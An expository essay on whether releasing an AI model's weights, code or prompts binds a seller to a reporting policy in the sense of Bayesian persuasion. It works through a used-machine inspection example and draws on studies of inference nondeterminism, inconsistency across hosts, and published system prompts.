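# Do released weights and inspectable code commit an AI system to a reporting policy?

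## What does a sender commit to in Bayesian persuasion, and what does a release contain?

Bayesian persuasion is a model of how one party influences another by controlling what the other learns. A sender chooses how to report on some fact, and a receiver reads the report and then makes a decision that matters to both of them. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows that the sender can often gain from this even when the receiver is fully rational and knows that the sender designed the report to suit itself. The result rests on the strong assumption that the sender binds itself in advance to a rule for turning what it learns into messages, and that the receiver knows the rule.

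People rarely bind themselves this tightly, but software might, since an AI system runs on stored numbers and code that its developer can publish. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr (2023), in *Signaling with Commitment*, list "algorithms, AI, or smart contracts" among the possible sources of a sender's commitment, along with institutions, contracts and reputation. They cite work on how commitment arises from the last three, but none for algorithms and AI. Whether publishing an AI system binds the party that uses it depends on what the commitment assumption requires and what the developer publishes.

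### A seller, a buyer and a machine

The fact that the receiver cares about and does not know is the state, written ω. Sender and receiver start from the same prior, a probability p(ω) for each state. The sender then chooses a reporting policy π(m|ω), which gives the probability of each message m in each state. (Economists call this object a signal, an experiment or an information structure.) One possible policy sends the same message whatever the state, another sends a different message for each state, and between them lie policies that draw the message at random. The receiver reads the message and works out her posterior, her new probability for each state, by Bayes' rule:

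P(ω|m) = π(m|ω) p(ω) / [π(m|ω₁) p(ω₁) + π(m|ω₂) p(ω₂) + …]

The numerator is the probability that the state is ω and the message is m. The denominator adds this up over all states to give the overall probability of m. Since π appears in every term, a receiver who has no idea what the policy is cannot do the calculation.

Bayes' rule also limits every sender. The receiver's posterior, averaged over the messages, must equal the prior, so a policy that sometimes raises the receiver's confidence must at other times lower it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit, so for any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, the sender can find a policy that produces it.

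"Bayesian Persuasion" uses the example of a prosecutor who designs an investigation to persuade a judge. The same numbers can describe a sale. A seller offers a used machine, and the seller's AI inspects it and sends the buyer a one-word report, "sound" or "unsound". Both sides know that three machines in ten are sound. The buyer gets a payoff of 1 if she buys a sound machine or declines an unsound one, and 0 otherwise. She therefore buys only if she thinks the probability that the machine is sound is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and in the model she buys.) The seller gets 1 for a sale and 0 for no sale, whatever the machine's condition.

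Without a report the buyer always declines. If the AI always reports the truth, she buys the 30 sound machines in every 100. The seller can do better with a policy that sometimes errs in its favour. Suppose the AI reports "sound" for every sound machine, and for an unsound machine with probability q. After "sound", the buyer's posterior is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

and this reaches 0.5 as long as 0.7q is no more than 0.3, which means q of at most 3/7. Up to that point each increase in q adds sales; beyond it the buyer stops buying altogether. At q = 3/7 the AI reports "sound" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and the seller sells 60 machines in 100, half of them unsound.

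No other policy produces more sales. The buyer buys only if their posterior probability that the machine is sound is at least 0.5, and the posteriors must average to the prior of 0.3, so the probability of a sale cannot exceed 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The AI should never call a sound machine unsound, because each sound machine reported as "sound" lets it report one unsound machine as "sound" too without pushing the posterior below 0.5.

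The buyer knows that half the machines with a good report are bad, so she isn't fooled, and buying one is still no worse for her than declining it. But she gains nothing from the inspection, because she decides correctly for 70 machines in 100, the same as if she declined them all.

The scheme requires the AI to call 40 unsound machines "unsound", even though calling any one of them "sound" would have sold it. If the seller can choose the word after learning the machine's condition, the situation is cheap talk, in which messages are costless and the sender is not bound by any commitment. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, studied senders who, like this seller, want the same thing in every state. In equilibrium, every message such a sender uses must bring the same payoff, because otherwise it would send only the better one. No machine can therefore be sold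 in the inspection example. If one message sold machines, every message would, so the buyer's posterior would always be at least 0.5, but the posteriors must average 0.3. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, state the result for the original prosecutor, whom the judge ignores and who never wins a conviction.

| Arrangement | Chance of "sound" if sound | Chance of "sound" if unsound | Sales per 100 machines | Buyer's correct decisions per 100 |
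|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | irrelevant, the buyer ignores it | irrelevant | 0 | 70 |
| Full disclosure | 1 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Commitment to the seller's best policy | 1 | 3/7 | 60 | 70 |

Lipnowski and Ravid also give a geometric account of the value of commitment. On a graph of the seller's payoff against the buyer's posterior, the payoff is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there on. A committed sender can join any two points of the graph with a straight line and get an expected payoff equal to the line's height at the prior. At the prior of 0.3, the line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) has height 0.6. A sender without commitment can use only horizontal lines, because its messages must all give it the same payoff, and the only horizontal line available at 0.3 has height 0. The value of commitment is the difference between the two heights, 0.6.

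The seller's best policy is also random. Kamenica and Lin prove that, with finitely many states and actions and setting aside knife-edge cases, commitment helps a sender if and only if the best committed policy has to randomise. (A seller who could commit but not randomise would disclose everything and sell 30.) With two actions and many states, commitment has no value for about a quarter of all possible combinations of preferences. Where it does have value, the randomness makes cheating hard to detect. The seller's policy gives a good report to three in seven unsound machines, so finding one unsound machine with a good report doesn't prove that the seller cheated.

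### What the assumption demands

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the receiver observes both the sender's choice of policy and the message, and the sender cannot later distort or conceal the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that this is a strong assumption but argue that it is weaker than it looks. For example, the equilibrium outcomes stay the same even if the sender can hide some of what it finds, provided that the receiver knows which test the sender ran and can verify whatever the sender does send.

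They also describe real settings that come close. The law may compel disclosure, as *Brady v. Maryland* requires American prosecutors to hand over material evidence that favours the accused. A school that knows a great deal about its students can commit to a coarse grading scheme, as can an agency that scores hospitals. Firms and university departments decide in advance, by contract or custom, what information they will collect for a performance or tenure review. Medical researchers must register the design of a clinical trial before they enrol anyone, and departing from it invalidates the study. Sometimes the receiver observes directly, as at a soft-drink maker's public taste test or when a customer tries out a limited version of a program.

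In several of these settings, a court, journal or regulator binds the sender. The trial version of a program seems closest to a released AI model, but a trial customer is learning about the program itself. The buyer of the machine needs the program to tell her about the machine, and she is not present when the seller's AI examines it.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) divides the commitment assumption into three elements: the receiver knows what tests the sender ran, the sender discloses everything it found, and the sender cannot fabricate or misreport a result. The paper then drops the first two and keeps the ban on fabrication. The sender can still do as well as under full commitment if it can always run at least one test and if the receiver has some response bad enough for the sender to deter deviations, such as declining to buy. In the inspection example,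 suppose the seller can test each machine twice and show the buyer only the better result. It uses a test that always passes a sound machine and passes an unsound one about 24% of the time. An unsound machine then passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.756², or 3/7. The buyer allows for this selection, and the seller again sells 60. So the ban on fabrication matters more than publicity does. This is a difficulty for an AI's reports, because text carries no proof of where it came from.

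Because publishing an AI system and running it are separate acts, a slightly different division is more useful for published systems. Commitment means that the reporting policy is fixed, known and followed. It is fixed if the sender cannot change it after choosing it. It is known if the receiver knows it well enough to work out what each message implies. It is followed if the message she gets is the one the policy produced from the true state. Arieli and Stewart's public choice of tests falls under "known", and their full disclosure and honest reporting fall under "followed". In the original model, the policy is fixed because the sender moves first and has no second turn. *Information Bargaining* (2025), a paper on persuasion in which both sides commit, traces the sender's power to this position and calls it a first-proposer advantage.

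These conditions can fail separately. If the seller publishes the 3/7 policy on Monday and installs a different one on Tuesday, the policy was never fixed. If the AI runs the 3/7 policy but the buyer cannot tell it from one that always reports "sound", the policy is fixed but the buyer doesn't know it, and it may be worth nothing to the seller. If the AI returns "unsound" and the seller types "sound", or the seller shows the AI photographs of a different machine, nobody has followed the policy, even if it is public and permanent.

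The seller's best policy puts the buyer's posterior at exactly 0.5 after a "sound" report, so the slightest suspicion takes her below the threshold, and sales fall from 60 machines in 100 to 0. A seller who expects suspicion has to report more honestly than the model's optimal policy requires. With q = 0.2, for instance, the buyer's posterior after "sound" is 0.68, and the seller still sells 44 machines in 100.

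Deployed systems probably fall short of the ideal. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, call the original model a "transparent commitment benchmark" and contrast it with recommendation systems. A platform may apply a binding policy in some cases and use its discretion in others, while the user sees neither the policy nor which case she is in. The policy is then neither known to the user nor always followed. Zhang and Li use this example to motivate a theoretical model and give no data on how common it is.

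### What a release contains

Many AI systems that write reports run on a language model, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. The units are strictly tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine what it computes. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. The model's input is its context, in which Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, include the user's prompt, the AI system's standing instructions, earlier conversation, retrieved documents and the output of other software.

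The network uses the context to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example in which the context is "The dog chased" and the candidates "cat", "ball" and "car" have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, which become probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. A program draws one token, adds it to the context and repeats the process until the text is complete. Decoding settings govern the draw. One setting is the temperature, which the program divides the scores by before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.86. Another is the seed, the starting point for the program's pseudo-random numbers. Hydari and Iqbal point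 out that the same weights, context, decoding procedure, pseudo-random state and computing environment always produce the same output.

A language model can therefore carry out the seller's best policy. Suppose the context describes an unsound machine, the only two candidates are "sound" and "unsound", and the network scores "sound" 0.29 lower. At a temperature of 1, the AI then reports "sound" with probability 3/7. However, the network's probabilities depend on the context, while a reporting policy depends on the state of the world, so someone has to turn the machine's condition into a context.

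A developer can publish any combination of a model's weights, the inference code that runs the trained model, the training code, the training data, and the prompts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the rest is public. An early example is LLaMA, whose weights and inference code Meta released in February 2023, according to Young's *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (2026). For a recent example, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so that others can run the model independently. The model has a context of a million tokens, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so whoever runs it can give it a great deal of text.

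"Open source" is a stricter label. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI, under which anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. To make this practical, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. In comparing the two labels, the Initiative objects that weights alone do not let outsiders reproduce a model or find the sources of its biases.

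| Item | Open-weight release | Open-source AI, as the Open Source Initiative defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | yes | yes |
| Inference code | usually | yes |
| Training code | no | yes |
| Training data | no, or a partial description | full description, and the data where the law allows |
| Prompt and decoding settings of a particular deployment | no | not mentioned |

Some critics find even this too lax. Schneier on Security's *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024) argues that training data is a neural network's real source code, because the data programs it, and that a definition that lets developers withhold some of that data makes no sense. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to rebuild a model or trace its faults, but it matters less for commitment. Once training ends, the weights determine what the network computes from a given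 context, whatever data produced them, although the data might still help an outsider guess how the network behaves.

The Open Source Initiative wrote its definition to protect reuse, which in one respect conflicts with commitment. One of the freedoms the definition guarantees is to modify a system "for any purpose, including to change its output", and the seller has that freedom as much as anyone else.

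The seller in the example could publish the weights of its inspection model, with or without the code and the data, or it could publish the prompt and keep the model private. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, the seller cannot alter their copies, so the policy looks fixed. The buyer may still be unable to work out the figure 3/7 from billions of numbers that nobody wrote to be read, or to tell whether the report she receives came from those weights. Which releases fix a reporting policy, which make it known, and which give the buyer reason to think that the seller followed it?

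## Which parts of an AI's reporting do weights, code and prompts fix?

A report on a machine goes through several steps before the buyer reads it, and the model's weights do their work in only one of them. Someone first gathers evidence about the machine, such as photographs, sensor readings and a mechanic's notes. Software selects some of this evidence for the AI's context and adds a prompt. The network computes probabilities from the context, and a program draws an output from them according to the decoding settings. More software may then edit the output or block it. (A host can also generate several outputs and pass on only one.)

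The reporting policy π(m|ω) is the combined effect of all these steps. Let x stand for a complete context, including the prompt. O(x|ω) is the probability that a machine in condition ω leads to context x, and P(m|x) is the probability that the model produces message m from that context. If nothing edits the output, then

π(m|ω) = Σₓ O(x|ω) · P(m|x)

For each possible context, the formula multiplies the probability that the context arises by the probability that the model responds to it with message m, then adds up the results. If software edits the output, the formula includes another factor, the probability that a given raw output becomes m.

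The weights affect the AI's reporting only through P, which also depends on the decoding settings and on numerical precision, which is how many digits the computer keeps when it stores and adds numbers. O depends on the mechanic, the cameras and the seller's own software, and a model release contains none of these.

| Step | Part of the formula | What the buyer would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | O | the inspection procedure |
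| Selecting evidence for the context | O | the seller's retrieval and filtering code |
| Adding instructions | O | the prompt, and the template that assembles the context |
| Computing probabilities | P | the weights, the inference code and the numerical precision |
| Drawing an output | P | the decoding settings |
| Editing or blocking the output | an extra factor | the seller's output software |

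Knowing P limits the policy somewhat. The chance that an unsound machine gets the report "sound" is an average of P("sound"|x) over contexts, so it must lie between the lowest and highest values of P("sound"|x). For a model that reports whatever its context shows, those values are 0 and 1, so knowing the weights doesn't narrow the range. If a model's answers hardly varied with the context, the seller would have less control over the reports, but the buyer would also learn very little from them.

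### A truthful model behind a filter

Suppose the seller publishes a model that reports "unsound" whenever its context contains a fault report, and "sound" otherwise. A mechanic examines every machine and writes a fault report for each unsound one and no others. Before the fault reports reach the model, the seller runs them through an unpublished filter that drops each one with probability d.

An unsound machine can now lead to two contexts. With probability 1 − d the fault report gets through and the model reports "unsound". With probability d the context contains no fault report and the model reports "sound". Therefore

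π("sound"|unsound) = (1 − d) · 0 + d · 1 = d

and the buyer's posterior after "sound" is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7d). At d = 3/7 this equals 0.5, and the seller sells 60 machines in 100. The truthful model delivers exactly the seller's best policy, the same one as a model that itself calls three in seven unsound machines "sound". A buyer who downloads the weights and tries them on fault reports will get "unsound" every time. With d = 0 the same weights give full disclosure, and with d = 1 they give a report that always reads "sound" and sells nothing.

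The seller can get this result without deleting anything. Suppose each unsound machine has one fault, which is equally likely to be in any of seven components, and the seller photographs only four of them. The photographs then miss the fault in three out of seven unsound machines, so d is again 3/7. If the seller announced the four components and something held it to them, this would be a commitment in Kamenica and Gentzkow's sense, since their sender can choose a coarse test. But the commitment would lie in the inspection procedure, because the seller could photograph all seven components the next day, or only one, without changing the model.

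Filters can also arise by accident. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models at commercial hosts, using data that the service AI Ping collected in the last quarter of 2025. Of the 29 hosts AI Ping listed, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Hosts of the same model accepted different context lengths, and Li and colleagues list truncation of long contexts as a risk of choosing a host. If the fault report came at the end of a long maintenance history, a host with a short limit might cut it off, and a truthful model would then report "sound".

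### Temperature, rounding and server load

Now suppose that the context is complete and the model itself does the randomising. As in the earlier example, the network scores "sound" 0.29 lower than "unsound" when the machine is unsound. Suppose also that when the machine is sound, "sound" scores so much higher than "unsound" that the AI always reports it. The table shows what the same weights and contexts produce at other temperatures, assuming the buyer knows the temperature.

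| Temperature | Chance of "sound" if unsound | Buyer's posterior after "sound" | Sales per 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 55 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0 |

So whoever runs the model can change one number on each request and move the policy from full disclosure to one under which nothing sells. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities add up to a chosen value. With top-p at 0.5, the program would keep only "unsound" for a faulty machine and so never call it sound.

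Numerical precision also affects a model's output. To save memory, hosts often quantise weights, which means storing them with fewer digits. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared quantised copies of two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with the full-precision originals. They ran two statistical tests on the models' text and a third on which tools the models chose when several would do the same job. At 8 bits per weight, they found no difference on any test. At 4 bits, they found differences on both text tests for both models, and on the tool test for Llama.

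Even small rounding differences matter when the seller's policy puts the buyer exactly at her threshold. If rounding raised the score for "sound" by 0.05, the AI would call 44% of unsound machines "sound" instead of 43%. The buyer's posterior would drop to 0.49, and she would stop buying if she knew of the change.

The same weights on the same computer may produce different text from the same prompt, even at temperature zero, where the program always picks the highest-scoring token and the output should not vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) tested this on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. At temperature zero, 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New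 York" and 8 as "New York City".

The cause is rounding combined with server load. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Working from left to right, it gets 0 for 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its low-level routines order their sums differently for batches of different sizes. Other people's traffic therefore changes the last digits of a model's scores. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the text depends on which token is chosen.

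Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that the order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds for a job on a smaller model that had taken 26.

This kind of variation is minor in the inspection example. The report is a single word, so rounding errors can change it at only one point, and only when the two scores are nearly equal. The rates over many machines would barely change. However, the buyer may be unable to reproduce a particular report even with the right weights, the right context and a temperature of zero.

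### One model, many hosts

Larger differences appear between hosts. In August 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compared companies that served OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. It ran the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, 32 times at each host. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports median scores ranging from 93.3% at the best hosts to 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of open models.

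Microsoft's Azure scored 80% because of its serving software, not the weights. It was running an old version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, which ignored the setting for how much reasoning the model should do, so every customer who asked for "high" got "medium". Within days of the first results, Azure had fixed this and scored 93.3%, while Amazon's service stood at 80%. Durner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Amazon trailed the leader by 6.3 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge that Artificial Analysis ran 16 times per host. Durner adds that higher scores for Amazon appeared later.

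Moonshot AI ran into the same problem with its Kimi K2 models and released a test for it, the K2 Vendor Verifier. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a host the same prompts that Moonshot AI sent to its own service and compares the tool calls that come back. A tool call is a structured request from a model to another program, such as to run a search. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer reports that Moonshot AI's service produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no malformed ones on about 4,000 requests. When the engineer ran the published weights on vLLM, they produced 218 valid ones.

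The engineer traced the gap to three faults in the surrounding software:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model carried on with the conversation as plain text instead of answering.
- It converted empty messages into a data structure, and the template then pasted that structure into the context as text.
- It threw away some valid calls because their labels had an unexpected format.

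The first two faults changed the context and the third changed the output after the model had produced it, so all three lay outside P. After Moonshot AI corrected its template, the count rose to about 1,000, but more than 300 other calls were still invalid. Part of the remaining gap came from software in Moonshot AI's own service that vLLM lacked. One component rewrote labels in the conversation history before they reached the model, and another, the "Enforcer", stopped the model from calling tools that the user had not offered. The downloaded weights therefore did not behave like the developer's own service.

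Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which accompanied the release of Kimi K2.6, attributes many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to misused decoding parameters. Kimi's own service now requires a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before it answers. When the developers tested other hosts, they found widespread differences from the official service.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) made the first systematic comparison of released weights with the services that offer them. They tested 31 services from nine companies that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They collected ten completions for each of 20 to 25 prompts and compared them with completions from Meta's weights at two levels of precision. Eleven services failed, meaning that their outputs differed significantly from those at both levels.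 On one task, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would alter a model's outputs.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) questions how much such tests can prove. It reports large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable host, and concludes that differences in the software that runs a model can produce false results. Wang and colleagues showed a similar problem under controlled conditions. They kept the weights, decoding settings and template the same but added a system message (the part of the context that holds standing instructions) containing only a single space. The test from *Model Equality Testing* then flagged three of five models as different.

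These are false alarms for anyone who wants to know whether a host has swapped the model, but not for the buyer. She cares about π, and a host that adds a space to every context has changed what the same weights produce.

Such additions are common. OpenRouter, a marketplace, passes requests to many hosts, which report how many tokens they processed. Wang and colleagues compared these counts with their own for 75 services and found that 44% departed from the model's official template. Nine services consistently processed between one and 25 more tokens than the researchers had sent, which suggests hidden text.

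This variation probably affects one-word verdicts less than prose, but it is harder to tell how much. *DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero to five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and found that their divergence from a local copy varied substantially, but it measured divergence token by token over long texts. The tool test in *AgentProv* is closer to the inspection example, because it records which of a few options the model picks and ignores the wording. When three different system messages were added to each of five models with the weights unchanged, the tool test reported a difference in one of 15 cases, while the text test reported ten. However, a typical agent program's instructions on how to call tools shifted the choices of two out of six models.

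### What Grok's published prompts explained

Publishing the prompt makes one more part of the context public. xAI began doing this in May 2025, after an incident with its chatbot Grok. On 14 May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt and promised to publish the prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change.

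The published prompts were of some use when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler in early July 2025. Anyone could see on GitHub that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that xAI deleted the line after the posts appeared. But xAI's explanation a few days later centred on an update to code upstream of the bot, which it said had made Grok susceptible for 16 hours to the content of users' posts, including extremist ones. In the formula, that update is a change in O, and the public prompt was only one part of O.

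Later that month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's posts when they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject. Its prompt contained no instruction to do this. xAI traced the searches to the model's reasoning that, as xAI's product, it should look up what the company or Musk had said, and changed the prompt to discourage this. The cause was in P. Someone who read only the prompt could not have predicted the searches, because the effect of an instruction, or of its absence, depends on the weights.

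The seller in the example would meet the same difficulty if it published a prompt that read "call three in seven unsound machines sound". *One Token Is Enough* (2026) builds on the finding that language models are reliably non-random when asked for a random number, each in its own way. The model's actual rate could be far from the rate in the prompt. If the model called half the unsound machines "sound", a buyer who knew this would have a posterior of 0.46 and would buy nothing.

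### Where the randomness comes from

A seller who tries to avoid these problems by running the model at temperature zero, with routines that make it fully deterministic, would lose part of the value of commitment. The same context would always lead to the same report, but by Kamenica and Lin's theorem the value of commitment is tied to the need to randomise.

Outside knife-edge cases, if a sender's best policy assigns a single message to each state, cheap talk would work just as well. The receiver strictly prefers the action she takes after each message, so a small change in her posterior would not change her action. If in some state the sender preferred the action that follows a different message, it could gain by sending that message in that state with a small probability, because the receiver would act as before. But the policy was already the best one available, so there can be no such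 state, and the sender is never tempted to switch messages after learning the state. Kamenica and Lin prove the converse, that if cheap talk can match the best committed policy, some policy without randomisation can match it too.

In the inspection example, a "sound" report under full disclosure makes the buyer surer than she needs to be in order to buy. The seller therefore also calls 3/7 of the unsound machines "sound", which leaves the buyer just sure enough.

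A deterministic rule based only on the machine's condition cannot give a report with probability 3/7. With two conditions and two words, there are four such rules. Two use a different word for each condition, so they reveal the condition and the seller sells 30 machines in 100. The other two use the same word for both conditions, and the seller sells none. The seller can therefore sell at most 30 in 100 with a deterministic rule, half of what it could sell by randomising.

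But an AI's context usually contains much more than the machine's condition. Kamenica and Lin discuss a school whose grades may depend on student attributes that neither the school nor employers care about. If those attributes vary enough, the school can produce any distribution of grades it likes with a rule that involves no chance. They call such grading unfair, because two students who are alike in every relevant respect can get different grades. A seller can do the same by having the AI divide a machine's serial number by seven and call an unsound machine "sound" if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. If serial numbers are unrelated to faults, this reproduces the 3/7 policy without a random draw. A neural network could learn a similar rule based on the background of a photograph or the wording of a form, where it would be harder to notice.

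The trick fails if the buyer can see both the rule and the serial number. For three machines in seven, she would know that the report reads "sound" regardless of condition, so she would ignore it, keep her prior of 0.3 and decline. For the other four in seven, the report would be true. The seller would sell 0.3 × 4/7 of its machines, or about 17 in 100, which is fewer than under full disclosure. The buyer would decide correctly for 87 machines in 100, up from 70.

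A published random seed would have the same effect if the buyer could work out from it what the AI would have reported about an unsound machine. To sell 60, the seller has to hide the seed, or whatever detail takes its place, until the buyer has decided. Until then, she has to accept the draw without being able to check it.

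## What can the sender still change once the model is public?

A downloaded file of weights doesn't change, but publishing it doesn't give the buyer the fixed reporter she needs, because her report comes from whoever runs the file. Li and colleagues make a similar distinction between a model and the service that a commercial host provides. They define the service by the model version, host, interface, context limit, price, speed, reliability and time of measurement. The time matters because a host can change how it runs a model without changing the model's name.

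### Who runs the model

If the buyer downloads the weights and runs her own copy, the seller can no longer swap the model, change the temperature or edit the answer. That leaves the seller only two ways to influence the report. It may have trained a slant into the weights before publishing them, for example by teaching the model to treat a certain kind of crack as harmless, and the buyer's copy will repeat that mistake. It may also supply the photographs, and can leave out any that show the faulty component.

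Giving the buyer the model also reduces the seller's sales if the model's errors are random. Suppose the model labels an unsound machine "sound" with probability 3/7, independently on each run, and never labels a sound machine "unsound". The buyer can run it five times on the same photographs. A single "unsound" proves that the machine is unsound. An unsound machine gets five "sound" reports in a row only 1.4% of the time, so five in a row raise the buyer's probability that the machine is sound to 0.97. The seller would then sell about 31 machines in 100, barely more than under full disclosure. Its best policy works only if the buyer gets one draw. A seller that expects buyers to run the model themselves would do better to bias the evidence or build a fixed bias into the weights, because repeated runs do not average those out.

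If the seller hosts the model, it regains all these powers, and the public file only describes what the seller might be running.

An independent host gains nothing from the sale, so it has no reason to favour "sound", but it does have reasons to cut costs. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that hosts are tempted to substitute smaller or quantised versions because large models are expensive to serve and customers want fast answers. Such a substitution could raise or lower the rate of false "sound" reports.

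The seller can also choose a different host for every request. Li and colleagues estimate that picking hosts this way would have cut the cost of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B by 37.8% compared with the developer's own service, and raised the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90%. Even a seller that switches hosts only to save money sends the buyer reports from a changing set of reporters. The seller can switch versions too, since hosts keep offering old models after new ones appear. And if the seller or anyone else retrains the model on, say, one brand of machine, this produces a new set of weights, and the published file guarantees nothing about them.

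| Who runs the model | What the seller can still change | Who else can change the reports |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | the evidence it hands over | whoever else supplies evidence |
| The seller | evidence, prompt, settings, weights, number of draws, final wording | whoever else supplies evidence |
| An independent host | evidence, prompt, most settings, number of draws, choice of host; also the wording, if the report passes through the seller | the host |
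| A firm that retrains the model and hosts it | the same as with an independent host | the firm, which also chooses new weights |

### When the published model writes only some of the reports

A seller that can interfere may do so only some of the time. Its staff might overrule the AI on a few machines, or a host might send part of its traffic to a cheaper model. *KBF* (2026) proposes a way to audit services that resell access to other companies' models. It calls the second practice mixed routing and notes that the chance of catching it depends on the share of requests affected.

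Economists have studied commitment that holds only with some probability. *Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment* (Min, 2021) shows that the sender's expected payoff never falls as this probability rises. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) derives the sender's best payoff when the sender cares only about the receiver's action. In this model, the sender announces a reporting policy, and with probability χ the message comes from that policy. Otherwise, the sender learns the state and chooses the message. The receiver knows χ but cannot tell whether the message came from the policy.

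In the inspection example, let q again be the probability that the published model calls an unsound machine "sound". Whenever the seller picks the word itself, it picks "sound", as long as that word sells machines. An unsound machine therefore gets the report "sound" with probability

χq + (1 − χ)

The buyer buys only if this is at most 3/7, which means that q can be at most 1 − 4/(7χ).

Suppose χ is 0.8. If the seller publishes the usual model, with q = 3/7, an unsound machine gets a good report 54% of the time, the buyer's posterior after "sound" is 0.44, and no machines sell. The seller can offset its own interference by publishing a model that gives unsound machines fewer good reports. With q = 2/7, an unsound machine gets a good report with probability 0.8 × 2/7 + 0.2 = 3/7, and the seller again sells 60 machines in 100.

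| χ | Best q for the published model | Posterior after "sound" if the buyer knew the model wrote it | Her actual posterior after "sound" | Sales per 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 2/7 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 60 |
| 4/7 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.46 | 0 |

At χ = 4/7 the published model is perfectly truthful. Below that point, the seller's own reports make a favorable report too unreliable to persuade the buyer, and sales drop from 60 to 0. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) gives a general formula for this threshold. If the prior is p and the buyer needs a posterior of at least t, χ must be at least (t − p) / (t(1 − p)). With p = 0.3 and t = 0.5 the threshold is 4/7, and raising t to 0.6 raises it to 5/7.

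Lipnowski and colleagues prove that sudden drops of this kind are common. Whenever commitment has any value, a slight loss of credibility causes one at some prior and some level of χ. In almost all cases, however, the drop does not occur at χ = 1. So a seller doesn't need perfect commitment, and publishing the model could be very valuable to it even if the model wrote only four reports in five.

The buyer in the example still decides correctly for 70 machines in 100, because the seller's interference offsets the model's extra honesty. Other receivers can gain from weaker commitment. Lipnowski and colleagues describe a political leader who wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. If the bank is fully independent, the leader asks for a report that is right three times in four, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If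 the bank is independent with probability 2/3, the leader has to ask for a fully accurate report to be believed at all, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. The firm gains because the leader now has to reveal bad news that the less accurate report obscured. The seller of the machine can't make bad news any clearer, since "unsound" already proves that a machine is unsound.

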